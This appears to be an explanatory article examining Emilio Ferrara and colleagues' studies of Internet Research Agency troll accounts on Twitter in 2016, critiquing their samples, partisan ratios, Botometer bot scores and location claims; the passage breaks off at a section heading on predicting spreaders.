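# Emilio Ferrara's research on Russian troll activity in the 2016 US election

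## The Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts and the studies of them

Emilio Ferrara is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies how people and software manipulate political discussion on social media. In 2018 and 2019, he and three colleagues published three papers on the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation in St Petersburg with links to the Kremlin, whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter (now X) around the 2016 US presidential election. The papers focus mostly on the Americans who engaged with the IRA's accounts. Many thousands of Twitter users retweeted these accounts, and Ferrara's group wanted to know what politics those users had, where they lived, how many were bots (accounts run by software) and whether anyone could have identified them in advance.

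### How the IRA worked and how its accounts came to light

Much of what the public knows about the IRA comes from American prosecutors. In February 2018 a grand jury charged thirteen Russians and three Russian companies over a scheme to interfere in US politics, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*. According to the indictment, which Fortune (2018) summarised, the IRA employed hundreds of people on its online operations, gave them lists of US holidays so that they could post suitable content on each one, and told them to focus on the most heated political issues, such as immigration and police misconduct.

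A year later, Robert Mueller, the special counsel who brought those charges, gave a fuller account in *Report On The Investigation Into Russian Interference In The 2016 Presidential Election* (2019). According to coverage gathered in *Mueller Report Roundup* (2019), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the IRA had two strategies on Twitter. Staff posted as invented individual Americans, and a separate network of bots amplified existing content. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, including US political figures who retweeted them. CNN (2019) reported that the IRA also set up activist organisations that looked as if real Americans ran them.

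Researchers call the accounts trolls. Ferrara's papers use the word only for Twitter accounts on a list of 2,752 IRA accounts that the US Congress released in November 2017. Twitter had identified the accounts and shut them down, so people could read the posts only if they had saved them earlier or bought them from someone who had. In October 2018, Twitter published an archive of the posts and images of 3,841 IRA accounts and 770 accounts that possibly came from Iran. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* counts more than nine million IRA tweets in the archive.

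Twitter later added a footnote to the archive saying that 228 of the accounts had no connection to Russia and probably belonged to an operation in Venezuela, which leaves 3,613. The two groups had looked alike partly because both had signed up using the same little-known broadband phone provider, BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported, and the correction undid findings by Clemson University researchers about a surge of IRA activity in mid-2017. Ferrara's results are probably unaffected, since they concern 2016. But his group used Congress's list throughout and accepted it without checking it. They concede in their second paper that they did not know how the list was compiled, and that its biases could have carried over into their work.

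### The three papers

Adam Badawy, lead author on all three papers, worked in USC's political science department and at its Information Sciences Institute, where Ferrara and Kristina Lerman also worked. Aseel Addawood, of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, joined them for the last paper. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman presented the first paper, *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation* (2018), at ASONAM, a conference on social network analysis. They examined the political ideology of users who retweeted trolls, how many of those users were bots, and whether the trolls did especially well in particular parts of the country.

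In *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?*, Badawy, Lerman and Ferrara (2018) then moved from description to prediction. They examined whether a program could tell which users would retweet a troll, and which of their traits would identify them. They hoped that a platform able to spot such users early could run a counter-campaign. The paper appeared in the companion proceedings of the 2019 World Wide Web conference.

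In the last paper, *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018), Badawy, Addawood and colleagues again examined ideology, bots and location, this time with far more troll posts. They also examined how close the trolls and their retweeters were to the centre of the retweet network as 2016 went on. A retweet network is a graph in which users are points and a link means that one retweeted another. The journal *Social Network Analysis and Mining* published the paper in 2019.

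Ferrara also studied the IRA with other co-authors. *Senator, We Sell Ads* (Dutt, Deb and Ferrara, 2018) examines its roughly 3,500 Facebook advertisements, and *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) presents a method for telling trolls from ordinary users.

### Two samples of tweets

The first two papers use the same dataset, the election-term sample. In the autumn of 2016 the team's software queried Twitter's search service every ten seconds and kept every tweet that contained one of 23 terms. Five terms referred to Donald Trump (#trump2016 and #neverhillary, for instance), four to Hillary Clinton, one to the Libertarian Gary Johnson and two to Jill Stein of the Green Party. Several of the others were about the debates. The sample contained 43.7 million tweets by 5.7 million users.

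This collection was not designed to catch trolls. The team gathered it a year before Congress released its list, using search terms that, as Luceri and colleagues note, Ferrara had also used in an earlier study of bots. When the team later checked the list against its data, it found 221 of the trolls, about 8% of those listed. Only 85 of the 221 had written original tweets, a total of 861, or roughly ten each. A troll could post often about police shootings and still not appear in the sample if it never used an election term.

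For the last paper the team bought its data. Crimson Hexagon, a company that sold access to Twitter's stream, still had the tweets that had disappeared from the site with the trolls' accounts. This full-year sample covers 2016 and includes whatever the trolls posted, on any subject. It holds 1,148 trolls, about 42% of the list, and 1,032 of them wrote 538,166 original tweets. For comparison the team added tweets by other users that contained the 23 election terms, plus tweets by the same people that did not. (The abstract calls all 13 million posts election-related, which does not fit with that last step.)

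| | Election-term sample | Full-year sample |
|---|---|---|
| Period | mid-September to 9 November 2016 | 2016 |
| Tweets, including retweets | 43,705,293 | 13,631,266 |
| Distinct users | 5,746,997 | 1,089,974 |
| Trolls found | 221 | 1,148 |
| Trolls who wrote original tweets | 85 | 1,032 |
| Trolls' original tweets | 861 | 538,166 |
| Users who retweeted a troll | 40,224 | 720,558 |
| Retweets of trolls | 83,719 | 3,540,717 |

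Users who retweeted a troll make up 0.7% of the people in the election-term sample and about 66% of those in the full-year sample. Retweets of trolls are about 0.3% of all retweets in the election-term sample and a third in the full-year sample. The full-year figures are so much higher because the team built that sample around the trolls. Neither sample measures how common it was to retweet a troll on Twitter as a whole, though the election-term figures do describe everyone who used a given set of terms over a given period.

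The first paper gives two end dates for that period. The abstract and conclusion say that collection stopped on 21 October 2016, while the data section says 9 November, the day after the election. The later date is almost certainly right. Badawy and colleagues used it in their slides of July 2018 and again in the prediction paper, for a dataset with exactly the same number of tweets. The stem "electionday" also appears 43 times in posts by the trolls that the researchers classed as conservative, which fits the later date. Yet the abstract catalogued for the published version, which changes only a few words of the preprint's, still gives 21 October, so someone who reads only the abstract will think that the study missed the last two and a half weeks of the campaign.

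Two smaller errors concern the trolls. All three preprints give the length of Congress's list as 2,752 in the text and 2,735 in a table, with no explanation. This doesn't affect the results, which all rest on the trolls that the team actually found. Badawy and colleagues also split the trolls' original tweets by political side, counting 44 from liberal trolls and 844 from conservative ones. The total is 888 tweets by 79 accounts, more than the 861 they attribute to all 85. The gap is too small to change any conclusion, but it is a reason to trust the exact figures slightly less.

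### Spreaders, and the three accounts they mostly retweeted

The authors use "spreader" for any user who retweeted a troll at least once. Reading a troll's post, liking it or arguing with it in a reply does not count, and neither sample records who merely saw one. The definition also does not take motive into account. Spreaders had no easy way of knowing that they were sharing the work of a Russian organisation, and Badawy and colleagues allow that they may have done it "intentionally or unintentionally". The title of that paper refers to people who "fall for" manipulation, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports.

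About 70% of the spreaders in the election-term sample (28,274 of 40,224) also wrote original tweets, compared with 3% in the full-year sample (21,338 of 720,558). The most likely reason for the difference is again how the team gathered the data, since many people probably entered the full-year sample only because they had retweeted something.

Spreaders in the election-term sample did not spread their attention evenly over 221 trolls. Three accounts drew 89% of the retweets:

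- **TEN_GOP**, with 49,286 retweets, claimed to represent the Tennessee Republican Party and had 100,000 followers, according to Fortune.
- **Pamela_Moore13**, with 16,532, claimed to be a Texan Trump supporter and had 70,000 followers, according to the passage of Mueller's report that WBIR, a television station in Tennessee, quoted.
- **TheFoundingSon**, with 8,755, had a name that plays on the Founding Fathers.

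TEN_GOP alone accounts for 59% of the retweets. The 218 trolls outside the top three received 9,146 retweets between them, an average of 42 each, and many must have had none. The first two papers' findings about spreaders, including their heavy lean to the right and the prominence of Tennessee and Texas, therefore largely describe people who retweeted three IRA personas, in eight weeks, in tweets containing an election term. A different successful persona might have attracted different retweeters. Badawy and colleagues give no such breakdown for the full-year sample, so it is hard to say whether a few accounts dominated there too.

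### Troll posts as a stand-in for fake news

The first paper presents all this as research on fake news. Untruth runs from mild exaggeration to outright lies, with no objective place to draw the line, so Badawy and colleagues made intent the key element of their definition. Because the IRA's accounts clearly set out to deceive, the researchers treated the accounts' posts as a proxy for fake news and retweets of them as a proxy for its consumption. They therefore didn't have to check whether any particular tweet was true.

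A troll's only deception may be about who is writing. An employee in St Petersburg who poses as a Texan and posts a Trump slogan has lied about who they are but made no other false claim. Plenty of IRA material was of this kind. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe summarises a study in which Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, of Clemson University, sorted the accounts into types. One type, the Fearmonger, spread fake news, including a hoax about poisoned turkeys around Thanksgiving 2015. Another, the Hashtag Gamer, almost exclusively played hashtag games, in which users compete to complete a joke.

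The first paper's word counts also support this. The most common stems in liberal trolls' posts include "2016electionin3word" and "betteralternativetodeb", which look very much like hashtag games, though they appear only five and three times. The most common stem among conservative trolls is "trumpforpresid", with 486 uses. The IRA's use of news was also mixed. In *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll*, Yin, Roscher and colleagues (2018) examined its use of both local and fake news, which the proxy does not distinguish. *Russian Trolls and Fake News*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, makes the broader objection that influence operations work on people's identities, and that the term "fake news" wrongly suggests they work mainly through information.

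Ferrara's group seems to have come to accept some of this. In the prediction paper they define trolls as users with a clear intent to deceive or create conflict, but they still describe the trolls as spreading misinformation about immigration and minorities, although they did not check any posts. In the last paper, Badawy and colleagues study the "intent to deceive" and call the trolls' output propaganda, and they decline to decide what is fake.

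That describes the data better. A retweet of TEN_GOP shows that somebody passed on a post from a disguised Russian account, but the post may have been a lie, a slogan or a link to an accurate story. Even the intent, though, was something the authors inferred from each account's place on Congress's list and did not measure.

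## Which political side spread the trolls' posts

The first paper's main finding is that conservatives spread the trolls' posts far more than liberals did. The election-term sample supports this, but most spreaders in the full-year sample are liberals. The most likely reason is that the election-term sample included only what the IRA posted about the election, and much of the IRA's material for left-leaning Americans was about other things.

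### How the papers decide who is liberal

Most Twitter users do not state their politics, so Badawy and colleagues inferred users' sides from the news they shared. The great majority shared none, and the researchers inferred their sides from the people they were linked to by retweets.

They began with lists of partisan news outlets from AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate the political lean of news sites. The lists held 249 liberal and 212 conservative outlets, and the team kept the five on each side that appeared most often in its tweets. HuffPost and Daily Kos were among the liberal five, Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit among the conservative five. A user who had posted more links to one side than to the other got that side's label, and the team dropped anyone with a tie. This gave 29,832 labelled "seed" users. (The paper also counts 10,636 users who tweeted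 links to the liberal five and 7,082 who tweeted links to the conservative five. That makes 17,718 at most, and the authors do not explain where the other 12,000 seeds came from. Perhaps those users only retweeted such links.)

The team then used label propagation to extend the labels to the rest of the retweet network, which had 4.7 million users. The seeds keep their labels, and every other user takes the most common label among the users linked to them, with each link weighted by its number of retweets. The program repeats this until the labels stop changing.

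Suppose that Ann shares HuffPost links and Bob shares Breitbart links, so both are seeds. Four other users share no news, and one of them, Tex, is a troll. If everyone updates at once, the labels spread like this:

| User | Whom they retweeted | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (seed) | nobody | liberal | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| Bob (seed) | nobody | conservative | conservative | conservative | conservative |
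| Carla | Bob 3 times, Ann once, Tex 4 times | none | conservative | conservative | conservative |
| Dev | Ann twice | none | liberal | liberal | liberal |
| Tex (troll) | nobody | none | none | conservative | conservative |
| Gina | Tex once | none | none | none | conservative |

In round 1, Carla has three conservative retweets and one liberal retweet, and Tex does not count yet because he has no label. Tex then takes Carla's label, and Gina takes Tex's. A fourth round would change nothing, so the program stops.

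Gina is labelled conservative only because she retweeted Tex, yet she then counts as evidence that conservatives retweet trolls. The real trolls were in the network too, since the team labelled 215 of the 221 this way. This circularity hardly matters for someone with hundreds of other retweets, and spreaders in the election-term sample posted about 300 tweets and retweets each. It matters more for people who appear in the data only a few times.

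To test the method, the team hid the labels of a fifth of the seeds, ran the program with the rest, and compared its guesses with the hidden labels. It did this five times, with a different fifth each time. Precision (the share of users given a label who really belong to that side) and recall (the share of a side's users whom the program finds) were both about 0.91. A second test, on users who had put one of the ten outlets' web addresses in their profile, gave 0.93. Both tests used people who shared or advertised partisan news, and they are probably the easiest to classify. The team had no outside data, such as party registration, to check the labels of the millions of other users.

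### What "31 times" counts

In the abstract of the first paper, Badawy and colleagues write that conservatives "retweeted Russian trolls about 31 times more often than liberals". But 31 is the ratio of conservative to liberal users among spreaders who also wrote their own tweets (27,382 to 892). The paper doesn't report how many times each side retweeted trolls.

According to the abstract, conservatives also "produced 36 times more tweets" than liberals. This comparison covers every tweet those same people wrote that matched an election term, and none of these are troll posts. Conservatives wrote more than 1.5 million and liberals more than 42,000, or about 55 per conservative and 47 per liberal, so the 36-fold difference mostly reflects the larger number of conservatives.

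Counting only people who wrote original tweets also widens the gap, because 45% of the liberal spreaders did so, compared with 72% of the conservatives. In the prediction paper, Badawy and colleagues give the fuller count of 38,233 conservative and 1,991 liberal spreaders, or about 19 to 1.

However, the sample held many more liberals (about 3.4 million) than conservatives (about 1 million). About 3.8% of the conservatives retweeted a troll, compared with 0.06% of the liberals. This 65-fold difference in rate is larger than any figure the authors report, and it is the fairest comparison of the two sides in this sample.

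Labelling errors make all these ratios uncertain. If the program mislabelled 9% of the roughly 40,000 conservative spreaders, it would count 3,600 conservatives as liberals, more than the 1,991 liberals it found. Every liberal spreader could therefore be a mislabelled conservative, but the group's behaviour suggests that at least some were liberal. The most common words in its tweets supported Clinton, and it linked most often to sites such as HuffPost and NBC News, while the conservative group linked to Breitbart and Infowars. However, fewer than half of the liberals wrote any original tweets, so these words are weak evidence about the rest.

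Errors of this size would not change which side had more spreaders. Even if 9% of the spreaders labelled conservative were really liberals, and every liberal label was right, conservatives would still outnumber liberals by more than 6 to 1.

The lead's claim about conservatives is harder to settle. In *Black trolls matter* (2022), Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues distinguish between how much disinformation each side is offered and how readily each side engages with it. The two can't be separated in the election-term sample. The program labelled almost equal numbers of trolls liberal (107) and conservative (108), but the conservative trolls wrote 844 original tweets and the liberal ones 44, so liberals had very little to retweet. That 19-to-1 ratio is the same as the ratio of spreaders. Two right-wing personas, TEN_GOP and Pamela_Moore13, drew 79% of all the retweets. Badawy and colleagues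 concede much of this in the prediction paper, where they write that they can learn little from their data about how liberals react to manipulation.

The number of original tweets is small partly because the IRA had changed its approach by then. According to *Engaging with others*, a study of how IRA accounts dealt with outsiders, the left-wing and right-wing trolls shifted to retweeting real users in September and October 2016, until such retweets made up more than 90% of their output. The trolls in the election-term sample show a similar pattern, with 6,457 retweets of other users and 861 original tweets. When someone shares a troll's retweet, Twitter credits the original author, so that person is not counted as a spreader. The sample therefore misses a large part of what both left-wing and right-wing trolls were doing that autumn.

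### The full-year sample, where liberals outnumber conservatives

For the last paper, Badawy and colleagues repeated the analysis on the full-year sample, with new seeds and a longer list of outlets. This time they found 446,979 liberal spreaders and 273,546 conservative ones.

| | Election-term sample | Full-year sample |
|---|---|---|
| Seed users | 29,832 | 10,074 |
| Precision and recall | 0.91 | 0.84 |
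| Liberal spreaders | 1,991 | 446,979 |
| Conservative spreaders | 38,233 | 273,546 |
| Original tweets by liberal trolls | 44 | 299,464 |
| Original tweets by conservative trolls | 844 | 215,617 |

The abstract doesn't mention that the headcount had reversed. It repeats, almost word for word, the first paper's conclusion that mainly conservatives helped amplify the trolls, and supports this with the claim that conservative spreaders produced about 8 times as many tweets as liberal ones. The paper's table lists 5,641,988 tweets by conservatives and 1,715,696 by liberals, which is 3.3 times as many, and nothing in the tables gives a ratio of 8.

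Even the correct figure concerns tweets in general. To know which side did more to amplify the trolls, one would need the 3,540,717 retweets of trolls split by side, and the paper does not split them. If the tweet totals above include those retweets, though, the totals set limits on the answer:

- **Lowest conservative share:** Suppose that all 1,715,696 liberal tweets were retweets of trolls. Conservatives then made the other 1,825,021, or 52%.
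- **Highest conservative share:** Each of the 446,979 liberal spreaders retweeted a troll at least once, by definition. That leaves at most 3,093,738 retweets for conservatives, or 87%.

On this reading, conservatives made most of the retweets, perhaps by a small margin, although they were the smaller group. The reading is probably right, because the authors remark that more than half of the spreaders' tweets were retweets of trolls (their figures give 48%), which makes sense only if the total number of tweets includes those retweets. But in the first paper they left such retweets out of the corresponding total. If they did so here too, the conservative share could be anything from 8% to 87%.

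### Why the two samples disagree

The first sample probably left out liberals mainly because it was collected using 23 election-related search terms, and most IRA posts were not about the election. Twitter (2018) counted 175,993 tweets by IRA accounts in the election period it investigated and classed about 8.4% of them as election-related. Twitter may have defined "election-related" more broadly or narrowly than the 23 terms did, but the sample must have missed the great majority of what the trolls posted in those weeks.

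The posts it missed were disproportionately aimed at the left. In the full-year sample, the most common word in liberal trolls' tweets is "police", with 15,498 uses, and "black", "shooting", "killed" and "cop" are also in the top twenty. Conservative trolls wrote most about Trump and Clinton, and also about refugees, terrorists and Muslims. Liberal trolls posting about their main subject would therefore seldom have used an election term, while conservative trolls often would.

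The search terms also partly shaped the word lists in the first paper, where Badawy and colleagues conclude that the trolls mostly promoted Trump. Several of the top words, including "trumppence16", "neverhillari" and "imwithh", are shortened forms of the search terms.

#### Which trolls counted as liberal

The program had only two labels to give, and not every troll fits one of them. Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, read through the accounts and sorted 1,133 of them by hand. When the two researchers separately sorted the same 50 accounts, they agreed almost completely. Their counts run from June 2015 to the end of 2017:

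- **Right Trolls:** 617 accounts with 663,740 tweets, which backed Trump and attacked mainstream Republicans as well as Democrats.
- **Left Trolls:** 230 accounts with 405,549 tweets, which posted mainly about race and often imitated Black Lives Matter activists.
- **News Feeds:** 54 accounts with 567,846 tweets, most of which posed as local news services under names such as OnlineMemphis and linked to real regional news.

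The Hashtag Gamers and Fearmongers make up the rest.

Some of the News Feeds may well have ended up among Badawy and colleagues' "liberal" trolls. The liberal trolls' common words include "man", "city", "state", "fire" and "officer", which look like words from local headlines. Badawy and colleagues say these trolls wrote about school shootings, but they base this on "school" and "shooting", which are separate entries in the list. The liberal trolls who wrote original tweets also averaged 979 each, compared with 355 for conservative ones, and News Feeds were by far the busiest type.

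This would explain why Badawy and colleagues found that liberal trolls wrote more than conservative ones, even though Linvill and Warren counted 1.6 Right Troll tweets for every Left Troll tweet. Freelon and colleagues, who left out the IRA's own retweets, found that left-wing accounts of all kinds wrote about half as much as right-wing ones. The last two counts cover longer periods, and Right Trolls were especially busy in the summer of 2017, so the comparison isn't exact.

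Accounts that posed as black activists are a much better explanation for the large number of liberal spreaders than News Feeds, which few people engaged with. Freelon and colleagues examined 218 accounts that Linvill and Warren had classed as Left Trolls and found that 107 presented themselves as black. These accounts had 73% of their tweets retweeted at least once, a higher share than any other type.

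In total, right-wing personas drew 25.0 million retweets, likes and replies, black personas 22.7 million and other left-wing personas 4.6 million. The two left-leaning groups together drew slightly more than the right-wing personas. The IRA's own accounts made under 3% of the retweets.

Freelon and colleagues list the first of Badawy's papers among the studies whose apparent gap between left and right may be due in large part to race. They add that a persona's race does not indicate the race or politics of the people who retweeted it. Still, their totals make it more plausible that the full-year sample found a real left-leaning audience.

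Calling the posts that audience shared "liberal" is also misleading. According to Linvill and Warren, Left Trolls supported Bernie Sanders, Clinton's rival for the Democratic nomination, and attacked Clinton. One wrote a week before the election that Clinton cared only about votes. A liberal who retweeted such an account may have helped the IRA in the same way as a conservative who retweeted TEN_GOP.

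#### The longer period and the looser labels

The full-year sample also covers the primaries and the summer, when the trolls had other subjects to post about. It is unclear how much this matters, because Badawy and colleagues do not report how many of the full-year spreaders were active from September to November alone. That count would have separated the effect of the dates from that of the search terms.

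The researchers also changed how they defined "liberal". In the first two papers, they left centrist outlets off the lists to identify clear partisans. In the last, they added centre-left outlets to the liberal list, bringing it to 641, and centre-right outlets to the conservative list, bringing it to 398. A user could now become a liberal seed by linking to CNN. Because both lists grew, the change did not necessarily favour liberals, but it makes the two headcounts less comparable.

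The wider lists also made the labels less accurate, with precision and recall falling to 0.84. That drop alone isn't enough to undo the reversal. If 16% of the 446,979 spreaders labeled liberal were actually conservative, and none of those labeled conservative were actually liberal, liberals would still lead by about 375,000 to 345,000. They would lose the lead only if more than 19% were mislabeled, again with no errors in the other direction.

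An error that large is conceivable. The 0.84 comes from seeds, who had shared political news. The average liberal spreader has fewer than four tweets in the whole sample, and at least one of them is probably a retweet of a troll. As with Gina, the program has little information about many of these people except which troll they retweeted. Their liberal label may only mean that they retweeted a troll with the same label. The full-year count is good evidence that posts by such trolls spread widely, but weaker evidence about the spreaders' politics.

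#### Evidence from replies

In a separate study, *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*, Freelon and Lokot (2020) avoid this circularity. They collected 2,057,747 replies to IRA accounts and grouped users who replied to the same accounts. Four right-wing communities contained 47.5% of the users, a left-wing one 16.5%, and one centred on black American issues 14%. Most of the rest were in a Russian-language community.

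They then estimated the politics of random users in each community from the politicians and other prominent accounts those users followed. This method doesn't depend on whether a user had retweeted a troll. On average, users in the right-wing communities leaned right, and those in the left-wing and black communities leaned left. People mostly replied to trolls who seemed to be on their own side. This supports the assumption that a troll's audience tends to share its apparent politics, and so gives some support to the labels in the full-year sample.

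By this measure, the right-wing audience was about one and a half times the size of the left-wing and black audiences combined, a clear lead but far below 19 to 1. The replies span nine years, and 46% date from 2017, after the election, so they can't show which side was ahead in 2016. Hjorth and Adler-Nissen (2019), in *Ideological Asymmetry in the Reach of Pro-Russian Digital Disinformation*, also found a lean to the right in a separate case, pro-Russian disinformation about the 2014 crash of flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Potential exposure to it on Twitter was concentrated among the most conservative users.

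## Bots, locations and the prediction of who would spread troll posts

The partisan counts include every spreader as if it were a person with political views, but an account that retweeted TEN_GOP could have been a bot. Badawy and colleagues tested for this with Botometer, a program that rates how closely a Twitter account resembles a bot. Of the spreaders they could score, they classified more than nine in ten as human.

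### How Botometer scores an account

Ferrara helped to build Botometer, which went online in May 2014 as BotOrNot. It had handled more than a million requests by the time Davis, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues described it in *BotOrNot* (2016).

Botometer takes an account's name, fetches its public profile and 300 recent tweets, and computes more than a thousand features from them. These include profile details, such as whether the profile still has Twitter's default look, and habits, such as how often the account posts and whether it retweets far more than it writes. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, then classifies the account. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no checks learned from accounts already labeled "bot" or "human".

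The bot score is the share of decision trees that classify the account as a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) warn in *Social Bots* that people very often mistake it for a probability. If an account scores 0.5, half of the trees classify it as a bot, but that does not mean half of all accounts with that score are bots.

Badawy and colleagues count an account as a bot if its Botometer score is above 0.5, a cut-off they say worked well in earlier studies. They also say Botometer is more than 95% accurate, but that figure seems to be an AUC, the chance that Botometer ranks a random bot above a random human (guessing would give 50%). Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020) that Botometer's makers reported an AUC of about 95% and warned that it overstated future performance because their training data was old.

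### How many spreaders looked like bots

In the election-term sample the team tried to score every spreader. The full-year sample had too many, so the team scored a random 200,000.

| | Election-term sample | Full-year sample |
|---|---|---|
| Spreaders submitted to Botometer | 40,224 | 200,000 |
| Spreaders with a score | 34,160 | 115,396 |
| Liberals above 0.5 | 75 of 1,506 (5.0%) | 3,528 of 68,057 (5.2%) |
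| Conservatives above 0.5 | 2,018 of 32,513 (6.2%) | 4,896 of 45,807 (10.7%) |
| Mean score, liberals | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Mean score, conservatives | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The abstracts give these shares in rounded form, as 4.9% and 6.2% for the first sample and about 5% and 11% for the second. The percentages are shares of liberal and conservative spreaders, though the abstracts refer to "users".

The gap between conservatives and liberals in the election-term sample could be due to chance, since the sample has only 75 liberal accounts, but the full-year gap is too large for that. Badawy and colleagues also report that conservative bots in the full-year sample posted about seven times as many tweets as liberal bots. That is a fivefold difference per account, about the same as the difference between conservative and liberal spreaders in general.

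Botometer returned no score for 84,604 of the 200,000 accounts, or 42%. Some of those users may have deleted their accounts or made them private, but others may have been bots that Twitter had already removed. *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb et al., 2019), a study of the 2018 midterm elections that Ferrara and Badawy co-wrote, found that Twitter had suspended 99.4% of the accounts without a score. Even if all 84,604 accounts were bots and the other scores were right, bots would make up 47% of the full-year spreaders. The same calculation gives 20% for the election-term sample.

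The scores also describe the wrong period. The team could not have known whom to score until Congress released its list in November 2017, so for anyone still tweeting regularly, Botometer used posts from a year or more after the election. By then, a person who had campaigned frantically in October 2016 might have been tweeting much less, and an account once run by software might have had a new owner.

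Luceri and colleagues also lowered the cut-off for classifying an account as a bot to 0.3, because the third version of Botometer had rescaled its scores so that 0.3 corresponded to the old 0.5. Badawy and colleagues don't name the version they used. The average conservative spreader scored about 0.3 in both samples, so a large share of them would have counted as bots under the lower cut-off.

### The dispute over Botometer

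Ferrara had already used Botometer to study the same election. In 2016 he and Alessandro Bessi estimated that 400,000 bots had posted 3.8 million tweets in the last month of the campaign, about a fifth of the election tweets they had collected. That estimate covered bots of any origin, whereas the later papers count bots only among accounts that retweeted the IRA. The estimate became one of the best-known results in the field, and critics had it in mind, among others, when they began to test Botometer.

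Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used Botometer to score 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019. The accounts belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly declared bots, and a set of users that Botometer's makers had labelled. They calculated that if 15% of accounts in a population were bots, and the cut-off was 0.76, much stricter than the one Ferrara's group used, 41% of the accounts flagged as bots would be human and Botometer would miss about 80% of the real bots. Over the three months, 27% of the declared English-language bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others.

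Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) make the harshest criticism in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. When they ran Botometer on members of Congress in April 2018, 47% scored above 0.5. A year later only 0.4% did, perhaps because Botometer's makers had added those politicians to the training data as examples of humans. The first test is more worrying here because Ferrara's group was scoring accounts around that time.

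Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected accounts that other researchers had counted as bots. One study of tweets about vaccines had used the 0.5 cut-off and flagged 3.8% of its accounts, a share similar to those in Ferrara's papers. Of the 121 flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation, including those of a paediatrician in California and a medical student in Rwanda. The other five used some automation, but not to spread anti-vaccine material.

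Two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, replied with other researchers in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They object that members of Congress and Nobel laureates are not typical users, since staff often run their accounts through special software. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil used a different model from the original when they failed to reproduce a German study. These are fair points, but neither explains the 116 ordinary accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had also checked the 27 politicians in their data whom Botometer wrongly flagged, and found automation in only one, who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others had stopped tweeting.

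Both sides agree that researchers should check a sample of flagged accounts by hand, but Badawy and colleagues report no such check. Many of the accounts they call bots may therefore be people who retweet a lot, write little and have few followers. The higher share of bots among conservatives may only mean that more conservative spreaders fit that description.

The broader finding that most spreaders were human is much more reliable. Any humans wrongly flagged as bots would strengthen it, while missed bots would weaken it. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer missed 61% of the declared bots in the harder of their two tests. Even if it missed that many here, and every flagged account really was a bot, bots would still make up only about 19% of the scored full-year spreaders.

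Rauchfleisch and Kaiser acknowledge that the fourth version of Botometer performs better than the one they tested. A new test would now be difficult because all versions depend on data from Twitter, which ended free access for researchers in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Yang and colleagues write that this stopped or suspended many projects, including work on bots.

### Where the spreaders lived

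The abstract of the first paper says that most retweets of the trolls came from Tennessee and Texas. This is probably a mistake. The two state totals are almost the same as the totals for the three most successful trolls:

| State | Retweets credited to it | Trolls | Retweets they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 49,277 | TEN_GOP | 49,286 |
| Texas | 26,489 | Pamela_Moore13 and TheFoundingSon | 25,287 |

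Since TEN_GOP posed as Tennessee Republicans and Pamela_Moore13 as a Texan, the numbers seem to reflect where the retweeted trolls claimed to live, not where the retweeters lived. The match is weaker for Texas because it holds only if TheFoundingSon also gave a Texas location, which is unconfirmed. But the body of the paper supports this reading, since Badawy and colleagues give the two state totals in a sentence about the locations in trolls' profiles.

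The rest of the paper also makes the abstract's version hard to believe. If it were right, the two states together would account for 90% of all retweets of trolls. But the team could place only 1.6 million of its 5.7 million users in the United States, because many left their location blank or wrote something unusable. It could hardly have traced that share of the retweets to two states.

Tennesseans may still have retweeted trolls unusually often. In their slides, Badawy and colleagues give each state's retweets of trolls as a percentage of all its tweets. South Dakota ranks first at 3.65%, followed by Tennessee at 3.61% and Wyoming at 3.20%. But if Tennessee had really produced 49,277 retweets of trolls at its 3.61% rate, its total would have been 1.4 million tweets. That is 13% of all the tweets the team could place in a US state, while Tennessee has about 2% of the population.

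The paper's maps are a better guide to where spreaders lived. They show all of the spreaders' election tweets, grouped by the location in each user's profile. New York stands out for liberals, and Texas and Florida for conservatives. These are some of the most populous states, so there is little reason to think from the maps that the trolls were especially successful in any one region.

For the full-year paper, Crimson Hexagon supplied the locations. It used the coordinates attached to a tweet where there were any, and otherwise estimated the place from clues such as the user's profile, time zone and language. For each state, Badawy and colleagues then calculated

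ρ = T / P

where T is the number of times that users on one political side retweeted trolls of that side, and P is the total number of tweets from the state. For conservatives the average across states was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.12. For liberals it was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

The authors name Wyoming as the standout for conservatives, with a ratio of 3.65. That is impossible, because retweets of trolls are a subset of all tweets and the ratio cannot exceed 1. It would also lie 28 standard deviations above the average, while the p-value they report for Wyoming, 0.001, corresponds to about 3.3. Working back from that p-value gives a ratio of roughly 0.73. The printed number may have come from the slides, where 3.65 is South Dakota's figure on the scale multiplied by 100. (The first paper has a similar slip. It says that tweets with exact coordinates make up less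 than 0.001% of the data, but 36,351 out of 43.7 million is 0.08%.)

Among liberals, only Montana (0.54) and Kansas (0.51) differed significantly from the average. Testing fifty states at the usual 5% level should produce two or three significant results by chance. Small states are also the most likely to have extreme ratios, because a few very active users can shift the total. Neither paper provides good evidence that the IRA succeeded in particular states.

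### Telling spreaders from other users

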